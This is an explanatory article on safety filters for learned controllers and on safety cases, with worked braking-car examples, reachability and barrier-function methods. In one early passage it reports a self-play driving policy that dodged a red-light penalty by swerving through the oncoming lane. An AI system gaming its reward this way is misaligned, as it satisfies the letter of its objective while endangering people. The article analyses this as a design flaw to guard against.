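# Safety filters for data-driven control and their place in safety cases

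## What is a safety filter, and what is a safety case?

A safety filter is a component that checks an automatic controller's commands while a machine is running and alters or replaces those that could lead to harm. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Filters come from control engineering and act many times a second, whereas safety cases come from safety engineering and are reviewed, often by regulators, before the system goes into service. Both matter for cars, aircraft and robots whose controllers learn their behaviour from data, because the usual ways of showing that a controller is safe work poorly on learned ones.

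### Data-driven control and why its safety is hard to show

A controller, or policy, is a rule that turns measurements of a system into commands for it. In classical control an engineer derives the rule from a physical model, while in data-driven control at least part of it comes from data. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways to obtain such a policy. One is imitation learning, where a program copies an expert's recorded actions. Another is reinforcement learning, where a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results and adjusts itself to increase that reward.

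A driving policy from the University of Tartu in Estonia is an example of reinforcement learning. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained small neural networks on a digital map of their city with 436 km of lanes. Copies of the same network drive the simulated vehicles, so the policy learns to drive among copies of itself. Ten times a second, the network receives the positions and speeds of nearby objects, the shape of the road around the car, the car's own speed and the next points on its route, and it returns a steering angle and an acceleration. It earns 0.25 points for reaching a route point and loses up to 1 + 0.1*v* points for hitting another vehicle, where *v* is the speed in metres per second. A crash at 10 m/s therefore loses it at most 2 points, as much as it earns by reaching eight route points. It also loses points for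 leaving the road, crossing a red light and accelerating harshly. One of the networks had about 600,000 adjustable numbers and trained on 630 years of simulated driving in little more than a week.

This car has no hand-written rule to brake for an obstacle. When the network brakes, it does so because training in simulation rewarded braking. The same process can produce unwanted behaviour. On test routes in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, the policy ran red lights. The researchers watched 110 of these violations and attributed about 84% to a mismatch between CARLA and the training simulator over what counts as running a light. In the other 16%, the car had swung into the oncoming lane to get past the signal. The training penalty applied only to crossing a stop line in the lane entering the junction, so the car could avoid the penalty by driving around the line.

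Learned drivers can do much better than this. Gigaflow, an earlier and larger policy that learned in a similar way, almost never ran a red light on the same benchmarks, and its developers reported more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents. Yet as far as Sisask and colleagues could tell, Gigaflow's reward for traffic lights was very similar to their own, and they do not explain the difference in performance. Much of the problem is that even when a learned controller is excellent, it is hard to tell this from how it was made.

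Conventional verification compares a system with its specification, but a learned function may have little specification to compare it with. As *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) points out, training shows a system examples of a task without defining the objectives directly. *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control* (Hess, Piscol and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the argument for safety then depends on whether the training data are representative and sufficient, and neither is easy to guarantee. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), for example, an imitation-trained policy that started close to the edge of the road steered too little and drifted off. Recordings of expert drivers rarely include that situation, so the policy had had little chance to learn how to recover.

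The situations that matter most are also the rarest. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) cites a rate of one police-reported crash per 800,000 km or so for human drivers in the United States, and a rate as high as one crash per 24,800 km in San Francisco. At the national rate, a fleet could record several hundred thousand kilometres of driving without a single crash for its engineers to study. This rarity also makes testing difficult, and estimates of the distance needed reach hundreds of millions of miles.

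More data would help, but no list of scenarios can be complete, because roads are what Hess and colleagues call an open environment, one that contains objects and events that nobody anticipated at design time. The world also changes after training ends, as when a new kind of vehicle appears or a city redesigns its junctions. Engineers call this data drift. The models are also opaque, so an engineer can inspect all 600,000 numbers in the Tartu network and still not know what it will do at a junction that is new to it. Schoellig and colleagues tabulate the guarantees that each family of learning methods brings to the running system. Their entry for model-free reinforcement learning, which learns without a model of how the system moves, is "none intrinsic". Some other families offer stronger guarantees, usually because they start with more assumptions about the system.

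### The control loop with a filter

A safety filter leaves the learned controller as it is and puts a check behind it. To describe the check, control engineers use a small vocabulary, which Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, set out for robots in general. The state is a collection of quantities that suffices to predict how the system will behave. For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, two numbers will do: the distance to the obstacle and the speed. The command is whatever the controller can set at each step, in this case the acceleration or braking, within the limits of the brakes and motor. The disturbance is everything else that affects the motion, such as wind, worn tyres and errors in the engineers' own model. The three combine in one equation:

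*x*ₖ₊₁ = *f*(*x*ₖ, *u*ₖ, *d*ₖ)

The dynamics *f* determine the next state from the current state *x*, the command *u* and the disturbance *d*. The failure set contains the states that the system must never enter. For the car, these are the states in which the distance to the obstacle is zero.

The loop then runs as follows:

sensors → state estimate → nominal controller → safety filter → actuators → sensors again

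Cameras, radar and wheel sensors measure the car and the road. Software combines the measurements into an estimate of the state. The nominal controller, which is learned or otherwise data-driven, uses the estimate to propose a command. The filter receives both the estimate and the proposed command. If the command is harmless, the filter passes it on unchanged; otherwise it sends a different one. The brakes, motor and steering carry out the command they receive, the car moves, and the sensors measure again.

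Hsu and colleagues distinguish the filter's monitor, which judges the proposed command, from its intervention scheme, which changes it. Both rely on a backup controller, a simpler policy that can keep the system safe when the filter steps in. In an example from Hess and colleagues, the car is 8 m from the obstacle and moving at 6 m/s, its brakes can slow it by 5 m/s every second, and the nominal controller does not brake. Stopping takes 6² ÷ (2 × 5) = 3.6 m. The filter can let the car roll on for a while, but it has to apply full braking by the time 3.6 m remain, or start earlier and brake more gently, because once the car reaches the failure set it is too late to intervene.

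The filter needs no information about how the nominal controller computes its commands. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, regard this as the main practical advantage. Checking the filter gets no harder as the nominal controller grows more complex, and engineers need not repeat the check each time they retrain the controller. They add that a filter is meant to increase confidence in safety, and that developers still need some confidence in the controller it supervises. The filter is also limited by the state estimate it shares with the nominal controller. If the perception software misses an obstacle, both compute as if the road were empty.

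A filter's guarantee also holds only under stated conditions. A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it is meant to operate safely. For the car, this might be dry paved roads in daylight below a certain speed. The domain also determines how large a disturbance the filter must handle, such as the strongest wind or the poorest grip. On ice, the same car might slow by only 2 m/s every second. Stopping from 6 m/s would then take 9 m, so a car 8 m from the obstacle would hit it whatever the filter did. Hsu and colleagues use this idea to answer the common objection that people who seek rigorous guarantees are chasing absolute safety. In their view, a guarantee only specifies the conditions under which a system will avoid a particular class of failures.

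### From harm to a safety case

Deciding which states belong in the failure set starts with safety engineering rather than control theory. Harm is injury to people or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as an obstacle in the car's path. Risk combines how severe the harm would be with how probable it is. According to Hess and colleagues, the industrial safety standards share the requirement that developers reduce risk to an acceptable level and demonstrate that they have done so.

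A safety case is one way to organise the demonstration. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, describes its parts as a claim about the system, evidence about its design and testing, and an argument that the evidence is enough to establish the claim. Standards and guidelines generally specify only the evidence a developer must produce and leave the argument implicit, whereas a safety case requires the developer to write it down. Rushby adds that such an argument falls short of proof, because nobody can test everything or know everything about the environment. Reviewers therefore have to judge whether the reasons are strong enough.

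Long arguments in prose are hard to review, so many developers draw them as diagrams. The Goal Structuring Notation is a widely used language for these diagrams. Its current definition is the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021), from the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British body. The table below applies the notation to a deliberately small argument about the braking car, with three claims.

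| Element | How it is drawn | Text in the car example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim 1 (the notation's word is "goal") | Rectangle | The car is acceptably safe from collisions with stationary obstacles. |
| Context for claim 1 | Rounded box | Operational design domain: dry paved roads, daylight, speeds up to 6 m/s. |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | Argue from the filter's guarantee and from the conditions it requires. |
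| Assumption behind the strategy | Oval marked "A" | The sensors report every stationary obstacle in time. |
| Claim 2 | Rectangle | The filter prevents a collision whenever the brakes can slow the car by 5 m/s every second. |
| Evidence for claim 2 ("solution") | Circle | Mathematical proof; test results for the filter software. |
| Claim 3 | Rectangle | On these roads the brakes can always slow the car by that much. |
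| Evidence for claim 3 | Circle | Brake tests; measurements of road grip. |

Solid arrows run from claim 1 through the strategy to claims 2 and 3, and from those claims to their evidence. Hollow arrows attach the context and the assumption. A claim is a statement that can be true or false. The strategy explains how the lower claims are supposed to establish the higher one together. Context sets the scope, so claim 1 does not cover ice. An assumption is a statement the writer deliberately leaves unsupported.

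A critical reviewer of this argument would probably question the assumption about the sensors first. Much depends on it, and in a real safety case it would have to become a claim with its own evidence. Much of the notation's value is that it makes such gaps easy to find, though it cannot close them. SCSC warns that drawing an argument in this form does not establish that the argument is true, and this diagram would look the same if the measurements of road grip were wrong.

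### Who does what

A safety filter enforces a property while the system runs, for example that the car never reaches the obstacle. In the safety case, engineers have to argue that this is the right property to enforce and that the conditions the filter depends on hold in practice. Hobbs and colleagues separate these concerns with two old questions: whether the engineers built the system right, which a proof about a filter helps answer, and whether they built the right system.

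Suppose the developers of the Tartu policy added a filter whose failure set contained only collisions. The filter would still let the car go around a red light through the oncoming lane if that lane was empty. The filter would be working as designed, but its failure set would be incomplete, and only a hazard analysis could reveal the omission. Hess and colleagues state that filters do not replace hazard identification or the definition of the operational design domain.

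A filter in turn helps the safety case, because it is a comparatively small component with a property that engineers can state exactly and, under explicit assumptions, prove. An argument about a learned controller alone has little firm support, for the reasons given above.

### Where the two ideas came from

Safety filters have roots in fault-tolerant control and flight safety. Fault-tolerant control contributed the practice of backing up a complicated controller with a simple, trusted one. The Simplex architecture of Seto, Krogh, Sha and Chutinan, for example, used this approach to let engineers upgrade control software on a running system. In aviation, the term run-time assurance usually refers to a trusted monitor and fallback that keep an untrusted function within bounds. The untrusted function can be a person. Hobbs and colleagues describe a student F-16 pilot who lost consciousness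 in May 2016 during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Safety cases grew out of industrial accidents and the regulation that followed them. According to Rushby, the British nuclear industry has used them for reactor design since the 1950s, after the Windscale accident of 1957, and legislation made them compulsory in 1965. In 1972 a government committee under Lord Robens argued that those who create a risk should be responsible for controlling it, and that regulations should set goals rather than prescribe methods. In 1988 an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people, and the official inquiry recommended safety cases for the offshore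 industry. Reportable offshore accidents in the UK fell by more than 75% within a decade, but we can't tell from that drop alone how much safety cases contributed.

Safety cases came to include an explicit argument only later, because of computers. In the late 1970s, Britain was considering an American reactor design whose safety-critical shutdown system relied on computers, and the engineers working on the safety case had no good way to fit computers into it. They therefore required an argument explaining how the evidence met the goals. Researchers at the University of York developed the Goal Structuring Notation in the early 1990s.

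Filters and safety cases developed in separate communities, and little published work connects them. Hess, Piscol, Bohn and Hohmann found that earlier surveys of safety filters covered algorithms and architectures but not how filters fit into safety standards and certification. To their knowledge, it remained unclear how far filters contribute to functional safety, the part of overall safety that depends on a control system working correctly. Their own survey discusses safety cases only briefly. They consider filters suitable for safety cases because a filter is based on a mathematically explicit set of safe states, but they leave open how much specification and testing work including filters would save.

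## How does a filter know which states are safe?

A state can lie outside the failure set and still be unsafe. The braking car needs 3.6 m to stop from 6 m/s, so if it is moving at that speed 2 m from the obstacle, it has not hit anything yet but can no longer avoid a collision.

Hess and colleagues call a state a potential collision state if some disturbance within the assumed bound leads from it to the failure set whatever the controller does. Removing the failure set and all potential collision states leaves the maximal safe set. A filter has to keep the system inside that set, or inside a smaller set where the controller can also keep it despite any disturbance within the bound.

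### From all future time to a single step

Safety here means never entering the failure set, however long the system runs. No filter can simulate an endless future, so control engineers rely on a property called invariance. A set Ω is robustly invariant if there is a control policy π such that

*f*(*x*, π(*x*), *d*) ∈ Ω for every state *x* in Ω and every disturbance *d* in *D*,

where *D* is the disturbance bound and *f* gives the next state, as before. The condition covers only one step. But after that step the state is in Ω again, so the condition applies again, and so on without end. If Ω also has no state in common with the failure set, it is a safe set, and π can serve as the backup controller. The filter then only has to check whether the next state will still be in Ω, which it can do many times a second.

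A set can exclude every failure state without being invariant. For example, a car that is 1 m from an obstacle and approaching it at 6 m/s satisfies the rule "keep at least 1 m from the obstacle", but it is about to break that rule even under full braking. A rule for the car has to account for speed as well as distance.

In continuous time there is no next step to check. The usual test is a theorem that the mathematician Mitio Nagumo published in 1942. Describe the set by a smooth function *h* of the state that is positive inside the set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. The set is invariant if and only if *h* is not decreasing at any point of the boundary:

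∇*h*(*x*) · *f*(*x*) ≥ 0 wherever *h*(*x*) = 0.

In this formula, *f*(*x*) is the velocity of the state under the backup controller, and the left-hand side is the rate at which *h* changes. Geometrically, the velocity at each boundary point must point into the set or along its edge (*Navigation in Unknown Environments Using Safety Velocity Cones*, 2020). Interior points need no check, because a continuous path cannot leave the set without crossing the boundary. The theorem assumes that each starting state leads to exactly one motion, and the version with *h* also needs the gradient of *h* to be nonzero on the boundary. If there are disturbances, the inequality must hold for every one within the bound.

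### The braking car, worked through

Hess and colleagues put the obstacle at *x* = 0, where *x* now stands for the car's position alone and is negative as the car approaches. The state is the pair (*x*, *v*), where *v* is the speed. The controller can choose any acceleration *a* between −5 and 5 m/s², and there is no disturbance. The nominal controller always commands *a* = 0.

Under full braking the car stops after *v*/5 seconds. Its average speed during that time is *v*/2, so it covers *v*²/(2·5) metres. It stops in time if its position plus this distance is at most zero, that is, if

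*x* ≤ −*v*²/(2·5).

These states form the safe set. No command stops the car in a shorter distance, so every approaching car outside the set will collide. The set is therefore as large as it can be for approaching cars.

To apply Nagumo's test, let *h* = −*x* − *v*²/10, the clearance that would remain if the car braked fully from now until it stopped. Its rate of change is −*v* − *va*/5. On the boundary, where *h* = 0, coasting makes this rate −*v*, which is negative, so the car leaves the set. Full braking makes it zero, which passes the test with no margin.

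The simplest filter passes the nominal command while *h* is positive and switches to full braking when *h* reaches zero. Starting again from *x* = −8 m at 6 m/s, the car makes the following run.

| Time | Position *x* | Speed | Clearance *h* | Command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | −8 m | 6 m/s | 4.4 m | Coast (nominal controller) |
| 0.73 s | −3.6 m | 6 m/s | 0 m | Full braking starts (filter) |
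| 1.33 s | −0.9 m | 3 m/s | 0 m | Full braking |
| 1.93 s | 0 m | 0 m/s | 0 m | Car at rest |

The car coasts for 4.4 m, brakes fully from *x* = −3.6 m and stops exactly at the obstacle. This counts as safe only because Hess and colleagues define a collision as *x* > 0. Once the filter steps in, the car moves along the boundary of the safe set, and it would cross that boundary if it braked at even slightly less than 5 m/s². *Nagumo's Theorem for Dubovitskij-Miljutin Tangent Cones* (2025) proves a stricter form of the theorem, for sets that remain invariant under small perturbations. This form requires the velocity to point into the interior of the set rather than along its edge.

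Engineers can also build the margin into the disturbance bound. Suppose the brakes may deliver anything from 4 to 5 m/s². The safe set then has to be based on the lower figure and becomes *x* ≤ −*v*²/(2·4). The filter now brakes at *x* = −4.5 m, after 3.5 m of coasting. If the brakes work fully and the filter holds them until the car stops, it stops 0.9 m short of the obstacle because the filter allowed for weaker brakes.

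### Worst-case and probabilistic guarantees

The guarantee with the weaker brakes is a worst-case one, since it covers every sequence of disturbances within the bound and makes no use of how likely each one is. A probabilistic guarantee starts from a distribution of disturbances and requires

P(*x*ₖ is outside the failure set for all *k* ≥ 0) ≥ 1 − δ,

where δ is the accepted probability of failure. Hsu and colleagues point out that the two coincide when δ is zero and the distribution covers the whole of *D*. For any larger δ, failures can happen even if every modelling assumption is correct.

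Some methods limit the probability of failure only at each step, so the period a probabilistic guarantee covers is worth checking. If a filter acts ten times a second, is 99.99% reliable at each step, and fails independently from step to step, its chance of running for an hour (36,000 steps) without a failure is below 3%.

Hsu and colleagues consider probabilistic guarantees reasonable for a robot vacuum cleaner. They are more wary of them for driving, where the dangerous events are often so rare that they barely affect a statistical assessment. A worst-case guarantee still depends partly on probability, because someone has to choose which disturbances to include in the bound, and including every conceivable gust and patch of ice would leave almost no safe states. According to Hess and colleagues, engineers either exclude disturbances beyond the bound from the operational design domain or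 show that they are rare enough. The choice between worst-case and probabilistic guarantees also arises when the model of the system comes from data. Schoellig and colleagues describe how engineers treat the model's error either as a bounded disturbance or as a probability distribution.

### Computing the maximal safe set

For the braking car, a line of algebra gives the maximal safe set. Most systems have no such formula, and the standard general method is Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which computes the set numerically. It treats safety as a game between the controller, which chooses commands to avoid the failure set, and an imagined opponent, which chooses disturbances within the bound to force the system into it. A state is safe if the controller can win from there against the best possible opponent.

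The mathematician Rufus Isaacs studied such games at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s, with pursuit and evasion as a typical case. He showed that a game with a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether the pursuer catches the evader, can be turned into a game with a numerical score, such as the closest distance between them. A strategy that is optimal for the score is also optimal for the original game. This helps because a computer can work with a score that varies gradually from state to state.

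To apply this to safety, let *x* be the whole state again, and let *g*(*x*) be its distance from the failure set, counted as negative inside the set. The score of a run is the smallest value of *g* during it, and the value function *V*(*x*) is the score of a run from *x* when both players play optimally. If *V*(*x*) is negative, the opponent can force a failure from *x*; otherwise, the controller can prevent one for all time. The zero level of *V* is therefore the edge of the maximal safe set.

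The computation runs backwards from the end of a finite game. At the last step the score is just *g*. For each earlier step *k*,

*V*ₖ(*x*) = min { *g*(*x*), max over *u* of min over *d* of *V*ₖ₊₁(*f*(*x*, *u*, *d*)) }.

The inner part gives the value of the next state under the best command against the worst disturbance. The outer minimum keeps the lower of that value and the current margin, because a later recovery does not undo a collision. The program repeats this calculation until the values stop changing, and they then hold for a game of any length.

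Suppose the car is again 8 m from the obstacle, but moving at 10 m/s, and each step lasts one second. At the last step, its score is the current distance, 8. One step earlier, the best command is full braking, which moves the car 7.5 m and leaves it 0.5 m from the obstacle, still moving at 5 m/s. The score drops to 0.5, so the state still looks safe. With two steps left, the car travels another 2.5 m and stops 2 m past the obstacle, so the score becomes −2. Adding more steps does not change the score. The formula for *h* also gives 8 − 10²/10 = −2, because *h* is the value function for an approaching car.

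The value function also defines the filter. A proposed command passes if the worst state it could lead to has a value of at least zero. Otherwise, the filter substitutes the command that makes this worst value as high as possible. Engineers call this a least-restrictive filter because it overrides only commands that could take the system out of the maximal safe set.

### The size of system that reachability can handle

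In most cases the program has to store *V* at the points of a grid that covers the state space. *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion* (Borquez, 2026) uses such a grid for a small wheeled robot in a 2 m by 5.6 m enclosure with four round obstacles. The robot moves at a fixed speed, so its state consists of two position coordinates and a heading. A spacing of 2 cm and about 2 degrees required 101 × 281 × 181 points, or roughly 5.1 million. Adding speed to the state, with 100 grid values, would raise the number to more than 500 million.

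Each additional state variable multiplies the work in this way. The table assumes 100 grid points per variable and four bytes per stored value.

| State variables | Example | Grid points | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Braking car | 10⁴ | 40 kilobytes |
| 3 | Robot with two position coordinates and a heading | 10⁶ | 4 megabytes |
| 4 | The same robot with variable speed | 10⁸ | 400 megabytes |
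| 6 | Rocket moving in a vertical plane | 10¹² | 4 terabytes |
| 13 | Quadrotor drone | 10²⁶ | 400 trillion terabytes |

Hsu and colleagues put the limit for general systems at about six continuous state variables. A coarser grid makes six just about possible, since 31 points per variable come to about 890 million points, but it also blurs the edge of the safe set. Borquez, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) considered grids unsuitable for their six-variable rocket and used a neural network instead, in *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*.

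Faster hardware has sped up these computations more than it has increased the number of variables they can handle. *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (Weekly and Bayen, 2026) presents a solver for a single workstation graphics processor. It solves a standard three-variable pursuit problem in 9 milliseconds and a four-variable one, with 31 points per variable, in 16 milliseconds. At 51 points per variable, the four-variable problem takes 0.22 seconds, too slow for a control loop that runs 30 times a second. Weekly and Bayen state that the exponential growth is unchanged and that they "only move the constants". The speed is still useful because a robot that can recompute the set in milliseconds can respond to a change in the wind or the obstacles. Earlier work usually computed the set once, over minutes or hours, and kept it for the whole mission.

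For larger systems, researchers replace the grid with a neural network that approximates *V*. *Contract2Reach* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a quadrotor with 13 state variables and a test system with 40. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (Feng, Sahin and colleagues, 2026) reaches 80, but on a benchmark that breaks down into small subproblems with a known solution, as few robots do. Even there, the network wrongly passed about 2.1% of the states that should have failed. *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering* (Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues, 2026) is closer to practice. It uses an eight-variable vehicle model and tests the resulting filter on a full-size car near the limit of its tyre grip, but describes the learned set as uncertified. As of late 2026, grids give dependable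 sets only up to about four to six variables, and the methods that go further lose the direct guarantee.

### What a perfect filter would achieve

An engineer who had the maximal safe set could define a command as safe if it keeps the next state inside that set under every disturbance within the bound. A perfect filter passes every safe command unchanged and replaces every other command with a safe one. Hsu and colleagues prove that such a filter exists and that, with it, a system that starts inside the set never fails.

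It also establishes that the filter does not lower the best performance a safe controller can achieve on a task. A controller designed only for the task can match that performance when it runs through the filter. This is because a controller that is safe against every disturbance issues only safe commands, which the filter never alters, and any controller combined with the filter is safe. One team can therefore build the filter without knowing the task, while another trains the controller without considering safety.

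However, this result is about the best controller for the filtered system, and an existing controller may not work well with a filter added. A controller developed without the filter may keep steering the system towards the boundary, and the filter will push it back each time. Hess and colleagues call this rapid switching "chattering".

One remedy is to train with the filter in place. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) treats the filter as part of the environment in which a reinforcement-learning program is trained. It proves that the system stays in the maximal safe set throughout training, and that learning algorithms which normally converge still do so. When run through the same filter, the trained policy comes as close as desired to the long-run performance of the best safe policy. Experiments on Safety Gymnasium, a set of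 simulated robot tasks, showed no violations during training, and final performance matched or exceeded that of unfiltered training. The theorem does not support removing the filter later, because a car trained this way can earn its full reward without ever learning to brake.

Both results assume that the model and the disturbance bound are correct, that the filter has access to the true state, and that the system starts inside the maximal safe set. Most importantly, they assume that this set is known. Hsu and colleagues concede that a perfect filter is infeasible to compute for most robots of practical interest.

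### The cost of a safe set that is too small

In practice, therefore, filters mostly use a smaller safe set. The result's safety guarantee still holds for any robustly invariant set outside the failure set, but its performance guarantee is lost because the filter now also rejects some harmless commands.

The extreme case is the set of all states in which the car stands still short of the obstacle. This set is easy to verify and needs no model of the brakes, but a filter that kept the car in this set would never let it drive forward. Hsu and colleagues mention milder versions from practice. Engineers who build robots to move among people call one the "freezing robot" problem, in which the robot stops because it finds no motion that is guaranteed to be safe. Some early self-driving prototypes found no gap that met their safety criteria on a moderately busy highway and took the off-ramp instead.

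The braking car shows how quickly the loss grows. If its engineers assume the brakes can slow it at only 2.5 m/s², the calculated stopping distance from 6 m/s doubles to 7.2 m, and the car may coast for only 0.8 m instead of 4.4 m. At 7 m/s and 8 m from the obstacle, the car would be outside the assumed safe set, so the filter could not guarantee its safety, although the real brakes would stop it in 4.9 m. Such caution can also create danger, for example when needless hard braking in traffic causes a rear-end collision.

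A large part of filter design is recovering as much of the maximal safe set as possible without computing it. Barrier functions use a formula to describe a reasonably large invariant set, while predictive filters start from a small invariant set and search at run time for a safe path back to it.

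## How does a filter correct an unsafe command?

When a filter rejects a command, it has to send the actuators another one. Some filters switch to a backup controller. Others solve a small optimisation problem at every step to find the safe command closest to the one the nominal controller proposed.

### Switching to a backup controller

In the Simplex architecture, engineers first verify a backup controller and work out its recoverable region, the set of states from which it can keep the system safe. For the braking car, with full braking as the backup, this region is the familiar safe set *x* ≤ −*v*²/10. While the system runs, a decision module repeats three operations:

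1. It receives the command that the nominal controller proposes.
2. It predicts the state one step ahead under that command.
3. If the predicted state lies in the recoverable region, it passes the command on. Otherwise it sends the backup controller's command.

The recoverable region is invariant under the backup controller, so a system that starts in it never leaves. This argument depends on a verified backup controller and a correct one-step prediction. If disturbances make the prediction uncertain, the decision module can compute every state the system might reach in that step and require all of them to lie in the region.

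The typical problem with switching is chattering at the edge of the safe set. The braking car chatters when the engineers assume its brakes deliver 4 m/s² and they actually deliver 5. The filter brakes at the edge of the assumed safe set, and the car slows faster than predicted and moves back inside. The filter then returns control to the nominal controller, which lets the car coast to the edge again. If the filter checks often enough, it applies the brakes at full force in short bursts for about four-fifths of the time, and the car slows by 4 m/s² on average. The car stays safe, but Hobbs and colleagues point out that such switching can wear out actuators, interrupt on-board equipment and make the ride unpleasant.

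The usual remedy is to make the filter wait longer before returning control to the nominal controller. A latched filter keeps the backup controller active until a separate release condition holds. The F-16's ground-collision system, for instance, continues its recovery manoeuvre until the aircraft is on a course clear of the ground. Hess and colleagues note that longer interventions leave the nominal controller less time in control. In the traditional Simplex design, the backup controller kept control permanently once it had taken over.

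In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) propose two release conditions that avoid both extremes. The decision module can simulate the nominal controller for a number of steps and return control only if it would not have to intervene again during those steps. More simply, it can wait until the state is some minimum distance from the switching boundary. Neither choice affects safety, provided the decision module never returns control in a state where it would have to intervene at once. In their experiments, the exact number of steps or distance made little difference.

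### Checking the backup's plan instead of the backup

Verifying a backup controller in advance can be as hard as the original problem. Linear systems have standard methods for constructing one, but nonlinear systems have no direct method, and the best backup available may itself be a neural network or an optimisation program. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes the need for a verified backup controller by using a decision module to check each of the backup's plans while the system runs. (CPS stands for cyber-physical systems, in which computers control physical machines.)

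At each step, the nominal controller proposes a command, and the backup controller extends it into a sequence of commands meant to end in a safe state. For a car, the sequence might steer to the side of the road and stop. The decision module simulates the sequence or, if the system is uncertain, computes all the states it could lead to. If the system would stay safe throughout the sequence and while its last command is repeated forever, the module stores the sequence in place of the previously stored one. Otherwise, it keeps the previous one. In both cases, it then sends the first stored command to the actuators and removes it from storage.

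Suppose the braking car works in steps of 0.1 s, and each proposed sequence consists of one step of coasting followed by full braking. From 6 m/s, the car covers 0.6 m while coasting and 3.6 m while braking, so the module accepts the sequence if the obstacle is at least 4.2 m away. If the car starts 8 m away, it coasts for seven steps, which leaves it 3.8 m from the obstacle. The module then rejects the eighth sequence and applies the braking commands it stored with the seventh, which stop the car 0.2 m from the obstacle.

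Mehmood and colleagues prove that the system stays safe whatever the two controllers do, provided that the decision module starts with a safe sequence of commands stored and accepts only safe sequences. This holds because the stored sequence is safe at the start, it remains safe after the system carries out and removes its first command, and the module replaces it only with another safe sequence. The system also stays safe if a controller crashes or a check takes too long, because the module can fall back on the stored sequence. In one of their examples, neural networks let two aircraft collide when used directly. When the decision module checked the networks' plans, they guided 15 F-16s across a circle while keeping them at least 1,500 feet apart.

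A module that rejected every new sequence would satisfy this safety theorem, so a second theorem gives conditions under which the nominal controller keeps full control. Its commands must always leave a safe sequence available, the backup controller must find a safe sequence whenever one exists, and the module must accept every safe sequence. In practice, the last two conditions hold only approximately. A weak backup controller or a slow check makes the car stop more often than necessary but does not endanger it.

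### Control barrier functions

A switching filter leaves the nominal command alone until the last moment and then overrides it completely. A control barrier function spreads the intervention out. Nagumo's theorem restricts *h* only on the boundary of the safe set, where *h* must not decrease. The barrier condition applies everywhere in the set:

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α(*h*).

Here α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far inside the set, where *h* is large, *h* can fall quickly, but near the boundary it can fall only slowly. On the boundary it must not fall at all, which is Nagumo's condition again. A function *h* is a control barrier function if, at every state in the set, at least one command within the actuator limits satisfies the inequality.

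The filter then solves this problem at each step:

minimise ‖*u* − *u*ₙₒₘ‖² over all commands *u* within the actuator limits that satisfy the inequality,

where *u*ₙₒₘ is the nominal command. If the nominal command satisfies the inequality, it is its own nearest neighbour and passes unchanged. For many machines, including the car, the rate of change of the state depends linearly on the command. The inequality is then linear in *u* and the problem is a quadratic program, a type that computers solve quickly. Hobbs and colleagues call filters of this kind active set invariance filters. As long as the program has a solution, the system cannot leave the safe set. When engineers have an explicit formula for *h*, the method does not even need a backup controller.

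For the braking car, the clearance *h* = −*x* − *v*²/10 changes at the rate −*v* − *va*/5. With α(*h*) = 2*h*, the choice of Hess and colleagues, the inequality becomes

*a* ≤ −5 + 10*h*/*v*.

The car may coast as long as the right-hand side is at least zero, which means *h* must be at least *v*/2. At 6 m/s this is a clearance of 3 m. The stopping distance is another 3.6 m, so braking starts at *x* = −6.6 m, whereas with the switching filter it starts at *x* = −3.6 m.

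From there on, the nominal controller still commands coasting, so the nearest permitted command is always the one on the limit, and the clearance halves about every 0.35 s. Braking rises from zero to 2.9 m/s² after half a second and peaks at about 4 m/s², below the car's maximum. The car covers the last few centimetres more and more slowly. The slope of α determines when and how abruptly the filter intervenes. With α(*h*) = 10*h*, the car would coast to *x* = −4.2 m and then brake much more abruptly. As the slope increases, the filter behaves more like a switching filter.

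The standard inequality assumes no disturbances. A robust version must hold for the worst disturbance within the bound, so the filter intervenes earlier and a suitable *h* is harder to find.

### When no command satisfies the inequality

The quadratic program may have no solution. This cannot happen with the car's *h*, because full braking holds *h* constant and the inequality never requires more than that inside the safe set. But that *h* came from an exact formula for the maximal safe set. Most systems have no such formula, so engineers usually have to try simpler functions.

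The distance to the obstacle, −*x*, does not work as the barrier function because its rate of change, −*v*, does not contain the acceleration, so the filter's command has no immediate effect on the inequality. High-order control barrier functions solve this by combining a quantity with its own rate of change. For the car, one such combination is *b* = −2*x* − *v*, which is positive while the speed in metres per second is less than twice the distance in metres. With α(*b*) = 2*b*, the inequality becomes *a* ≤ −4*x* − 4*v*.

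Now suppose the car starts 8 m from the obstacle at 8 m/s. It could stop in 6.4 m, and the inequality allows it to coast at first. About 0.27 s later, the inequality requires braking harder than the car's limit of 5 m/s², so the program has no solution. The car is then 5.9 m from the obstacle and needs 5.2 m to stop. Full braking would still stop it in time, but the solver reports an error instead of returning that command.

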